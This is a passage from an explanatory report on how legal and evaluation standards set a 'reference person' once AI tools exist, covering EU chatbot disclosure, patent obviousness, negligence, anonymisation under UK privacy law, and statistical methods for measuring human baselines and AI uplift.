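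The Commission's deepfake test also excludes plainly impossible scenes, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, and generally excludes film effects that viewers don't expect to be real. *Show your work* (2026), an analysis of the guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that deployers consider "incidental audiences" as well as intended ones. The Commission limits the audience to people the deployer can reasonably foresee. For example, a company that puts a video in its internal newsletter doesn't have to assume that someone will leak it to the public.

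For products open to everyone, the two tests may give similar results, since the Commission also denies the chatbot exception when vulnerable users are less likely to recognise the AI. The difference matters more for specialised audiences, where most people recognise the AI and a few don't.

### Should the law expect people to get better at this?

The practical meaning of Article 50(1) could change even if its wording stays the same for decades. The exception would broaden as people learn more about AI and narrow as AI systems become more convincing. The Commission plans to review its guidelines as technology and society change, but it doesn't say how it would weigh these two trends against each other.

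Notices would still help people who know how common AI is, though a provider might argue that better public knowledge will eventually make notices unnecessary. If 95% of helpdesks used AI, the customer talking to "Sam" could assume he was a chatbot and would usually be right, even if she noticed nothing unusual in his replies. But she would be wrong about the human staff at the other 5%, and the same assumption would be a poor guide elsewhere, such as on a dating site where most profiles belonged to real people.

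Training people to recognise AI may not help for long. Someone who learns to look for odd phrasing or a robotic voice will do worse when a new model no longer has those faults, and the training may make them overconfident. Expecting more of professionals is fairer when their employer has told them which systems are AI, since they then don't need to detect anything.

It is also safer to have modest expectations of the average consumer, because leaving out a necessary notice can do more harm than adding an unnecessary one. An unnecessary notice takes up a line on the screen and makes people slightly more likely to ignore other notices. If a necessary notice is missing, someone may follow financial advice or confide in a companion when they would have acted differently had they known they were dealing with an AI.

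The disclosure rule may itself make undisclosed AI harder to recognise. Once people are used to chatbots announcing themselves, a reasonably well-informed person will tend to assume that anyone who doesn't is human. Greater public knowledge of the rule can therefore be a reason to narrow the exception for obvious cases, because an undisclosed chatbot is more misleading to people who know the rule well.

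## Skilled persons and careful professionals in patent, negligence and privacy law

Under EU law, the average consumer should be able to recognise an AI system without any tools. Three other legal tests involve people who have tools, so judges and officials have to decide whether those tools include AI. In patent law, the reference person is a skilled worker in a technical field. In negligence law it is a careful person or professional, and in UK privacy law it is an intruder trying to identify the person an anonymous record describes.

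### The person skilled in the art

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. Inventors can't get one for something that would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means the technical field. European law calls the same requirement "inventive step".

Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a post on a patent law blog, divides the US test into three steps. An examiner or judge

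1. gathers the "prior art", meaning everything people have already done that relates to the invention
2. works out how the invention differs from it
3. decides whether an ordinary researcher in the field would have found those differences obvious.

The more capable patent law's "skilled person" is assumed to be, the fewer inventions qualify for a patent. This hypothetical researcher knows all the relevant prior art, which no real person does, but has only ordinary creativity.

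The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, has listed five factors for setting the level of skill: the problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of the people working in it. The two sides in a case can propose very different levels, as in a dispute over oil-refining catalysts that law professor Ryan Abbott describes in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). An expert for Mobil, which owned the patents, proposed a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience. An expert for Amoco, which wanted the patents declared invalid, proposed a doctorate and several years' experience. The court settled on at least a master's degree and two or three years' experience.

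None of the five factors mentions tools, but US judges and examiners have generally considered tools anyway, according to *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), an article on AI in drug discovery. In a 2009 case, *In re Kubin*, the Federal Circuit relied on the fact that gene-cloning techniques were well known and reliable when it decided what a skilled person could do.

The European test covers tools more clearly. The European Patent Office's *Chapter VII*, from the 2025 edition of its guidelines for examiners, gives the skilled person the "means and capacity for routine work and experimentation" normal in the field. The skilled person can also be a research team. This baseline therefore includes whatever tools are routine at the relevant date, normally the "priority date", when the applicant first filed for a patent.

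The European Patent Office (2026) brought in a new edition of its examination guidelines on 1 April 2026. According to Bucher's *Antibody Claims*, it treats alternative antibodies as obvious if a researcher could reach them using only known techniques, so routine tools can matter a lot to whether an invention counts as obvious. The office expects less of the skilled person's talent and daring. xepc.eu's *CLR I D 8.1.3 Definition of the person skilled in the art* summarises appeal decisions in which the skilled biotechnologist is conservative and avoids unpredictable areas. In one of them, the board refused to define the skilled genetic engineer of 1978 as a Nobel prize winner.

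### Would the skilled person ask a chatbot?

Some parties have tried to use chatbots as stand-ins for the skilled person. *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, an article by the patent attorney firm GJE, covers two appeals in which a party relied on ChatGPT's reading of a technical term in a patent. The appeal boards rejected the answers because the chatbot may have drawn on documents from after the priority date, nobody in the case knew what its training data contained, and its answer could change with the wording of the question. In a third appeal, the board wanted independent sources for a statement from Microsoft Copilot, even though the statement might well have been correct.

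These decisions are about whether a chatbot's answer proves what a skilled person would have understood, and they don't settle whether that person would have had a chatbot to use. A court could reject ChatGPT's answers as evidence and still accept that most engineers in a field use it every day.

Four German patent attorneys, Gierse, Buchheim and two colleagues, took up this second question in autumn 2025 in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*. They write that, in the prevailing view, the skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI. They also point out that an archived model can overcome the objection about dates. Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model, in summer 2023, so a party challenging a patent application dated after September 2023 could give the archived model the technical problem and see whether it proposes the claimed invention.

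The result would depend on how many times the party tried. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an archived model proposes the claimed invention in 3% of runs. The chance of getting it at least once is 1 − 0.97^n, where n is the number of independent runs:

| Runs | Chance that the model proposes the invention at least once |
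|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 95% |

A challenger who can run the model 100 times and submit the best answer will nearly always make the invention look obvious. A rule would have to set the number of runs and the share that must succeed, and Gierse and colleagues expect disputes over both.

There is also a risk of hindsight, because under the European method the office formulates the problem after seeing the invention. The archived model would then be given a question that nobody had asked at the priority date, and coming up with that question may have been the hard part of the invention.

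### The US request for comments and what followed

In April 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office published its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered prior art and the skilled person. Its questions, as listed in DWW's *US Patent and Trademark Office Requests Comments on Impact of AI*, included whether the "person" has to be human, how the availability of AI affects the level of skill, and how the office should find out which AI tools are in common use.

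The replies were divided. Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era* reports that some stakeholders wanted the level of skill to rise as AI contributes more to innovation. Drug companies were more sceptical. According to Ni, the biotechnology company Amgen argued that a person with access to AI would have extraordinary rather than ordinary skill, and the industry association PhRMA described AI drug discovery as recent and still highly experimental. Both have an interest in keeping the level of skill low, since drug companies depend heavily on patents, but evidence about actual use could confirm or refute PhRMA's claim.

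The office doesn't appear to have followed up with a rule on the skilled person's AI tools. In November 2025 it issued guidance on who counts as an inventor, a separate question. Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic* explains that an inventor must still be a natural person and that AI-assisted inventions get no special rules. Any future guidance on obviousness would have limited reach. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) points out that examination guidance binds examiners but not courts.

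The Federal Circuit has meanwhile gone further than the patent office. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a dispute over heart-monitoring technology, it accepted that a skilled person could apply machine learning beyond the exact uses described in earlier publications. Ni infers that a skilled person in the drug industry could arguably use any machine-learning algorithm in the prior art. That extension is plausible, but the case was about published methods and didn't decide whether the skilled person can hand the whole problem to a commercial chatbot.

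### Abbott's argument that AI raises the bar

Abbott made the fullest case for giving the skilled person AI before chatbots were in common use. His argument has five steps:

1. Patents restrict competition, so the law should not grant them for advances that would happen in the ordinary course of work.
2. The skilled person represents the average worker in a field.
3. Computers already make average workers more knowledgeable and creative, and machines will eventually do much of the inventing.
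4. The skilled person should therefore have the tools that average workers have, and should become an "inventive machine" in any field where using one is the standard way to do research.
5. A more capable skilled person finds more things obvious, so the bar for patents will keep rising until, perhaps, nothing clears it.

Abbott would first add a sixth factor to the Federal Circuit's list, "technologies used by active workers". He applies this to the Mobil case, where the skilled person would still have a master's degree and a few years' experience, but would also have a system like IBM's Watson with data on every catalyst in every field. A refining catalyst might then be obvious because it closely resembled an ammonia-making catalyst that a refining chemist might never have come across.

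Abbott suggests that once machines do most of the research in a field, examiners could ask whether a standard machine can reproduce the invention. They might give the machine all the public information and a day to work. If two systems dominated the field, he would reject an application only if the invention was obvious to both, so that a company could still earn patents by building a better system than its rival's. He would also make applicants disclose when a machine had done the work of an inventor, which would show the patent office how common such machines were. In May 2024 the office's director declined to introduce a new disclosure requirement like this.

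The drug companies object to the third step, because we can learn little about the average worker from a tool that few researchers use. John Villasenor, whose work Ni discusses, adds that the most advanced systems are often too expensive for most inventors. Ni replies that US courts have treated techniques as routine even when they took a lot of time and money. Ni is right about cost but doesn't address how many people use the tool.

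The fourth step combines a modest proposal with a radical one. Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA*, would keep a human as the skilled person and assume that this human has the field's tools and the good sense to use them. Abbott expects both versions to have the same result, since the average worker could invent either way. But the results could differ whenever a person has to choose the right data, frame the problem or notice a wrong answer, as the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues suggests.

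Written Description doubts that the fifth step would matter much, because few cases seem to depend on how skilled the person is. The law doesn't define how hard something has to be before it stops being obvious, and making the reference person smarter doesn't define it either. The post also questions whether a machine test would be more predictable, because someone would still have to decide what problem to give the machine.

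Its most important criticism concerns the first step. A drug molecule may be easy to think of and still need years of expensive clinical trials, which no company would pay for if competitors could copy the drug as soon as it was approved. If AI makes the molecule obvious, the company loses the patent, but the trials cost just as much. Abbott accepts that society would need other ways to pay for such work. For drugs, the cost of trials is a strong reason not to let the bar rise automatically as the tools improve.

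Ni shows that AI could also make patents too easy to get. Prior art excludes confidential material, so the skilled person has only public models and public data, while a drug company may have far better models and data of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's private model finds a molecule in nine out of ten runs and the best public model finds it in one out of a thousand. The molecule was routine for the company but will look surprising to an examiner who imagines a researcher using the public model. The baseline is too low because the reference tools are worse than the applicant's.

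In Europe, raising the skilled person's ability would affect how much a patent must disclose as well as whether the invention is obvious. A patent has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and the European Patent Office assumes the same level of skill for this requirement as for obviousness. A skilled person with AI would find more inventions obvious but would need less explanation to reproduce them, so applicants might get fewer patents and disclose less in each one.

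These objections are weakest against the modest version of Abbott's proposal. If most people in a field used a tool at the filing date, it is hard to justify defining the skilled person as someone without it. Haque (2024), in *Non-Obvious Razor & GenAI*, suggests that the patent office make such a rule workable by keeping its own AI models, perhaps indexed by month or even day, so that examiners could consult one from the time of filing.

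### The T.J. Hooper and tools that a profession has neglected

Patent law generally treats a tool as available to the skilled person only if it is known or routine. A negligence court can go further and hold that people should have used a tool even though most of their competitors did not.

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owner could point out that tug companies didn't generally supply receivers.

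Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the danger it guarded against was serious.

The case doesn't oblige everyone to buy each new device. A receiver that cost as much as the tug, or that picked up a false storm warning every other day, would have been much easier to leave ashore. Hand later put the reasoning into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

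B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability.

In an invented example of how the formula might apply to a software developer, an AI tool that scans code for security flaws costs USD 2,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious data leak from 3% to 2%. A leak would cost customers USD 500,000, so the tool prevents an expected loss of USD 5,000 a year, and going without it looks careless. If the tool also raises so many false alarms that the developer spends 100 hours a year on them, at USD 60 an hour, the burden rises to USD 8,000. That is more than the expected loss, so a careful developer could reasonably do without the tool. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows why an AI tool's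 error rate matters as much as its price.

Developers are also harder to hold to a professional standard than doctors or lawyers, because they don't usually need a licence and US courts have generally declined to recognise a special tort of "computer malpractice". Many disputes over bad software are about contracts instead. When a negligence claim does go ahead, the court asks whether the developer took ordinary reasonable care, and it makes little difference whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line. A developer who releases an agent's payment code without running basic tests is careless in the same way as one who releases untested handwritten code.

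Hand's reasoning also applies when a profession adopts a tool too eagerly. If most developers stopped reviewing code from AI agents, a developer whose unreviewed code caused serious harm could argue that skipping review was common practice. A court that follows *The T.J. Hooper* could still find the developer negligent, on the ground that the whole profession was careless.

### Doctors, AI advice and mock jurors

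Courts have given medical custom more weight than the custom of tug owners. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did, although since *Bolitho* (1997) a judge can reject an opinion that has no logical basis. US courts have also traditionally relied on what other doctors do. In an exception, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession didn't expect it for people under 40.

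A radiologist is therefore fairly safe from liability for not using AI while many competent colleagues also work without it. That would change once AI became part of normal practice for a particular scan. It could change earlier if a tool was so cheap, reliable and useful that a court treated it like the glaucoma test, but plaintiffs would need more than a high benchmark score. They would need good evidence that the tool helps patients in hospitals like the defendant's.

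Doctors who do use AI worry instead about how a jury will react when they disagree with it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor received advice from an AI system and the patient was later harmed. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

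Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how an AI system's findings affect whether people hold a radiologist liable for missing something. In one version, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Participants were less likely to side with the patient against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they were told how often its alarms were false.

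That last result is reassuring, because jurors see only the case that went wrong, and dismissing a real alarm can look much worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system flags 100 scans and only five contain a bleed. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 95% of the time, and one with any skill at choosing which flags to dismiss would be right more often.

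Participants in both experiments read a short description, heard no opposing experts and didn't deliberate as a jury, so the findings are better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts. They still give doctors a reason to follow AI advice they disagree with, or to avoid using a system that leaves a record of its advice. It isn't clear that either would be good for patients.

### Lawyers and the duty to check

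Lawyers have clearer instructions in the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), which applies the association's model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. They need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. How thoroughly they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that might learn from it and reveal it to others.

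The opinion doesn't require lawyers to use generative AI, but it accepts that they may eventually have to use it to do some tasks competently, as happened with electronic legal research. This resembles *The T.J. Hooper*, except that the bar association expects the duty to arise as the tools improve and spread, while Hand imposed a duty on an industry that had barely started to adopt radio.

Most AI cases involving lawyers so far have concerned careless use. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge imposed a USD 5,000 penalty after lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them when questioned. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and warned that serious failures could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the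 police.

These were disciplinary matters, not negligence claims, but they are useful evidence of the standard of care. Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes, and a false citation can seriously harm a client, so not checking is hard to justify under Hand's formula. A client who sued for negligence would also have to show that the mistake caused a loss, for instance because the lawyer would otherwise have won the case.

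The duty to check is less clear when checking is expensive. A lawyer might use AI to sort a million emails before a trial because nobody could read them all. Reading every email would defeat the purpose, but the lawyer could check a random sample and compare the AI's error rate with that of human reviewers. If the AI makes fewer mistakes, insisting on human review could be the less careful choice.

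### The motivated intruder

UK and EU data protection law covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous information. An organisation that wants to publish medical or financial records therefore has to decide whether somebody could work out whose they are.

Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, so a merely theoretical possibility of identification doesn't count. Relevant factors include the cost and time required, the technology available when the organisation processes the data, and technological developments.

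The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) turns this into a test with a reference person, the "motivated intruder". *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes the intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody in the data. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and might question people who know that person or advertise for information. The ICO's list of obvious sources includes "AI tools, such as generative AI chatbot tools", alongside church records and genealogy websites.

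The motivated intruder falls between the typical user and the upper tail. This person has ordinary ability but unusual determination, since most people never try to identify anyone in a dataset. The ICO's 2012 code of practice assumed an intruder who had no specialist knowledge or equipment and didn't resort to crime. Its current guidance tells organisations to consider stronger intruders for financial data, confidential files and other valuable data, including people who might use specialist equipment or break the law.

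The intruder must also do more than guess. If a bicycle-hire company publishes slightly altered totals for each bicycle, a neighbour may guess that a keen cyclist rode the one with the highest total. The ICO doesn't treat this as identification, because many bicycles have similar totals, so the neighbour can't be reasonably certain.

### What language models change for anonymous data

Language models can make it much easier to identify people because they can connect small clues across large amounts of text. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) tested this on people who post under pseudonyms. In the most successful test, a system using language models correctly matched about two-thirds of the accounts it was looking for, and about nine in ten of its proposed matches were right. The best method without a language model found almost none at the same level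 of accuracy.

Cost matters legally because the ICO expects organisations to take a method of identifying people more seriously as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective. In a hypothetical example, an investigator needs three hours at GBP 40 an hour to identify one person from their posts, and an AI system needs GBP 2 of computing. A stalker with one target would save GBP 118 by using the AI system, while a company identifying 10,000 people would pay GBP 20,000 instead of GBP 1.2 million. A search that an organisation could once reasonably dismiss as too expensive may now be "reasonably likely".

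Lermen and colleagues worked with written posts and conversations, which are full of details about people's jobs, homes and opinions. A hospital table that contains only age bands and regions gives a language model far less information for identifying people, so the results don't imply that every anonymous dataset is now identifiable. The greatest concern is free text, such as interview transcripts, support messages and doctors' notes, that still contains personal details after an organisation has removed the names.

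Data that was anonymous when an organisation released it can become personal data later. The ICO requires organisations to keep their assessments under review. It gives the example of a public authority that released statistics about a programme each year for three years and refused in the fourth. By then, the programme had fewer participants, press reports had revealed more about them, and a prominent event had given people a reason to try to identify them. A better AI tool could also make people identifiable from such statistics, even if nothing about the programme had changed.

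Review is much less useful after publication. The authority could withhold its fourth set of figures but couldn't retrieve the first three from everyone who had downloaded them. An organisation that publishes free text therefore needs a wider margin of safety than one that shares the text with ten researchers on a secure system and can withdraw their access.

The law doesn't require proof that data is safe against every future AI system, because the test is about reasonable likelihood. Researchers could fairly object to such a requirement, since nobody could meet it and trying to would keep valuable medical data out of reach. But "technological developments" has to include improvements that an organisation can already foresee. A release in 2026 would be hard to defend if it was safe only if language models never got better at research.

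### How the three tests assign tools, skill and date

| | Patent law | Negligence law | UK privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference person | Ordinary worker or team in the field | Reasonable person or professional | Motivated intruder |
| Tools | Relevant prior art and routine methods | Customary tools, and sometimes neglected ones that are cheap and reliable | Public sources, AI chatbots, and specialist tools if the data is valuable |
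| Skill | Ordinary creativity | Reasonable care, including checking | Reasonable competence and strong determination |
| Date | Filing or priority date | Date of the conduct | Time of processing, with later reviews |
| Effect of adding AI | Fewer patents | New duties to use AI or check it | Less data counts as anonymous |

The date used to judge which tools were available has the largest practical consequences. Suppose a much better AI research tool goes on sale on 1 March 2026. An examiner should ignore it when assessing a patent application from February, and a court shouldn't blame a doctor for failing to use it in February. But if a hospital published patients' stories in February after removing their names, an intruder can use the new tool on them in March, and the hospital can't show that the stories are still anonymous by pointing to what tools could do in February.

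## Methods for setting the level

A company with a 15-point uplift threshold needs a numerical baseline to apply it, whereas a patent examiner can decide what was obvious to a skilled person without giving that person a score. The five main ways to get a numerical baseline are asking experts, testing a sample of people, running a randomised trial, studying usage records and surveys, and building a numerical model of a competent person.

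### Expert judgement and the Angoff method

Professional examiners often set pass marks with the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Adapted to AI tools, it has four steps:

1. A panel of judges agrees on a description of a minimally competent user, including the tools that person has.
2. For each task, each judge estimates the probability that this user would succeed.
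3. The organiser adds up each judge's estimates. The total is the number of tasks that the judge expects the user to complete.
4. The organiser averages the judges' totals.

Here is an invented example with three judges and four tasks:

| Task, with a chatbot or agent | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long contract | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Build a household budget spreadsheet | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
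| Find the mistakes in an answer about tax | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Automate a weekly sales report | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The average total is 2.4 out of 4, so the level is 60%.

An exam board would use 60% as the pass mark, but as a baseline it is only a prediction of how well the minimally competent user performs. Ricker points out that the method works for any group in the population, so the judges can also picture someone else, such as the median user.

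*Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text on examinations, cites a definition of standard setting in which a good pass mark comes from a rational and consistent procedure and there is no "true" pass mark to find. A baseline, by contrast, does have a correct value once the panel has settled who the user is. If the judges estimate that such users succeed 60% of the time, a test with real people who fit the description can prove the estimate wrong.

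The judges' disagreement gives some idea of the uncertainty. Ricker uses the standard deviation of their totals as the error of the final score, which gives 0.3 tasks here, or 7.5 percentage points. The usual formula for the error of an average also divides by the square root of the number of judges, which gives about 4 points. With only three judges, both figures understate the uncertainty. If the totals of all similar judges followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for their average would run from about 41% to 79%.

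Many panels make their estimates twice. Novakovic, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, describes UK vocational examinations in which judges make their final estimates after a discussion and seeing statistics on how candidates performed. A judge who has misjudged a task can use the statistics to correct the estimate. Discussion is riskier because judges may move towards the most confident person's view, which would bring their totals closer together without making them more accurate.

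*Enhancing standard setting*, a guide for judges in medical education, acknowledges that researchers have questioned the method's reliability. It is probably less reliable for AI tools than for medical students, whose abilities change slowly. Suppose an update lets agents automate the weekly sales report almost unaided, raising the user's real chance of success on that task to 0.8. The correct total would then be 2.9, or about 73%. A panel unaware of the update would still arrive at 60%, and the judges' close agreement would not reveal the mistake.

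Experts may also overestimate ordinary users because experts know what to ask a model and can tell when its answer is wrong. A doctor who had tried the chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues might well have expected the public to do far better with them than the participants did. Judges should therefore use the exact tools in the baseline and watch a few ordinary people attempt the tasks before making any estimates.

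Expert judgement is most useful where a test would be illegal, dangerous or very expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, accepts it as a substitute for human test results. The standard recommends a systematic procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the others' answers. In its illustration, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds that a model scoring 45% to 65% on a test is moderately concerning. This sets a threshold for concern rather than a human baseline, because the experts were asked how worrying a score is and not how well any person would do.

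### Testing a sample of people

Testing people replaces the judges' guesses with results. Researchers recruit people who fit the description, give them the reference tools and tasks, and count the successes. If 60 out of 100 people succeed, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%. (This is the Wilson interval, one of several standard versions.) Roughly speaking, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

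1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of people. Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. With 240 successes among 400 people, it runs from about 55% to 65%.

Baselines for dangerous tasks are often near zero. If none of 100 people succeeds, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 30 of every 1,000 people who try.

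Attempts are also not the same as people. Suppose 20 people do five tasks each and succeed in 60 of the 100 attempts. Someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next, so 100 attempts by 20 people contain less information than single attempts by 100 people. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of attempts per person and r is the correlation between attempts by the same person. If r is 0.3, the 100 attempts are worth about 45 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 46% to 73%.

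None of these formulas corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Researchers who advertise on a forum for AI enthusiasts will probably recruit unusually skilled users, and even 10,000 of them would make the estimate more precise without making it representative of typical users.

Pay affects how hard people try, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated participants produce a baseline that is too low, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In their example report, experts earn USD 200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to USD 200 for a high score. Such incentives suit a baseline for determined attackers, but they could make ordinary office workers look more careful than they usually are.

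Training should match the baseline's skill level. An hour's lesson on choosing a model and checking its answers would turn some default users into competent ones, so researchers measuring default use should leave it out. People who need the lesson to reach the stated level should get it before the test starts, or the early tasks will partly measure how fast they learn.

A baseline can depend heavily on the time limit. If 40% of people finished a task within an hour and 60% within four hours, both figures would be correct baselines for different amounts of time. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that test conditions should often resemble those of a potential attacker. By that standard, a two-hour test is a poor measure of what someone with three free months could do.

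Researchers also have to check which tools participants used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings. A log of the test computer won't show that a participant asked a chatbot on their phone, so an important test may need a supervised room. The rule about which tools are allowed also has to be clear. In the sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, participants have unrestricted internet access "excluding AI assistance tools", which doesn't specify whether they may read the AI-written answers in a search engine.

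If human results will be compared with an AI system's, people and the system should take the same test. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both the same instructions, response format and tools, and keeping the test questions private so that a model can't have seen the answers in training. Private questions are just as important for people with internet access, who might otherwise find the answers online.

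Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how much the answer format affects scores. On an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required them to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

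The same difficulty affects a comparison that Reed and colleagues make themselves. They add expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and find that the model beats the experts on three of six tests and may equal them on the others. On the virology test, however, the experts had to find every correct answer, while the model had to find only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference, but it makes the experts' score on that test too low for a fair comparison.

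### Randomised trials

Testing a sample of people with last year's tools can establish a baseline. Measuring how much a new model adds usually takes a randomised trial, which needs far more people if the effect is small.

The number depends partly on the trial's power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For success rates, the approximate number of people in each arm is

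n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of a depends on the false-alarm rate (1.96 for the conventional 5%), and b depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). With these values, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 people per arm, or 3,120 altogether.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a much stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, since early mistakes could mislead a young field. This raises a to 2.81. The table gives the number of people per arm for both rates, with 80% power, to the nearest ten:

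| Success without and with the model | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,650 |
| 50% and 60% | 380 | 650 |
| 50% and 65% | 170 | 280 |
| 10% and 25% | 100 | 160 |

A company with a 15-point threshold could run a useful trial with a few hundred people. Ruling out a 5-point effect would take thousands, and there may not be that many virologists or experienced hackers.

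The guidelines' default advice only partly solves this problem. They advise researchers with no better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which they describe as conservative. If half the control arm completes a task, that effect is roughly a rise in the completion rate from 50% to 65–70%. A trial sized to detect it would probably miss a 5-point rise. Testing whether the model helps novices more than experts would require about four times as many people again.

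Researchers first publicly register their plan for the trial, including one main outcome, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. They then measure each participant's knowledge of the subject and experience with AI, and randomly assign people to arms within groups of similar ability so that one arm doesn't get most of the experts by chance. Both arms should have the same interface apart from the AI features, because a tidier screen could improve performance by itself. Graders should not know which arm the work came from.

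The main analysis should compare everyone according to the arm they were assigned to, even if some ignored the model. Suppose 70% of the treatment arm uses the model, and the arm as a whole scores 7 points higher than the control arm. The effect of offering access is 7 points. The effect on people who used the model is about 10 points (7 ÷ 0.7), provided the offer made no difference to the others and nobody in the control arm got access to the model. A company deciding whether to release a model to the public may need the lower figure, while a regulator worried about determined attackers needs the higher one.

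Researchers should also record effort. People with an interesting new tool may work longer, and people who learn that they are in the control arm may give up early. Some of the measured uplift would then come from motivation rather than from the model's advice. The result could still be valid, since a tool that keeps people working may also keep an attacker working.

Randomisation can establish that access to a model caused a difference among the participants, but not that the difference would be the same for other people, other tasks or a later model. The control arm's success rate has the same limits as a rate from any other sample, because random assignment makes the two arms similar to each other but doesn't make either representative of the public.

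### Usage records and surveys

Company records cover far more people than any trial, and they show behaviour outside a laboratory. They are best for deciding which tools the reference person has and how skilfully they use them. For example, 19% of the monthly users in OpenAI's enterprise data had never tried the data-analysis feature, and a baseline that assumes ordinary office workers use such a feature should account for this. Company records are much weaker evidence of how well people perform, since they rarely show whether the work succeeded.

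Surveys can include people who don't use a product. For a fair picture, researchers need to sample the whole population, for instance from an address register, instead of recruiting through the product. It is better to ask what someone used for their last three tasks than whether they use AI "often", because "often" means different things to different people. Answers can still be wrong because people forget, or don't realise that a familiar program contains AI. If participants consent, researchers can check some answers against logs.

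A good survey can also help correct for a test sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in the earlier test use a chatbot every week and 20 don't. 52 of the weekly users succeed (65%) and 8 of the others do (40%), for 60 in all. If a survey shows that only half the population uses a chatbot weekly, the estimate for the population is the average of 65% and 40%, or 52.5%. This correction depends heavily on the 20 people who don't use one weekly, and the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 22% to 61%, so it would have been better to recruit more of them.

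Records and surveys can't easily show the effects of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of severe selection bias when people choose whether to adopt a tool. At a hypothetical company, developers who adopted a coding agent finish 70% of their tasks on time, compared with 55% for the rest. Ten points of that 15-point gap existed before the agent arrived, when the future adopters finished 62% on time and the others 52%. The adopters have since improved by 8 points and the others by 3, so a better estimate of the agent's effect is 5 points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the agent, which may be false if the adopters were the people most eager to learn.

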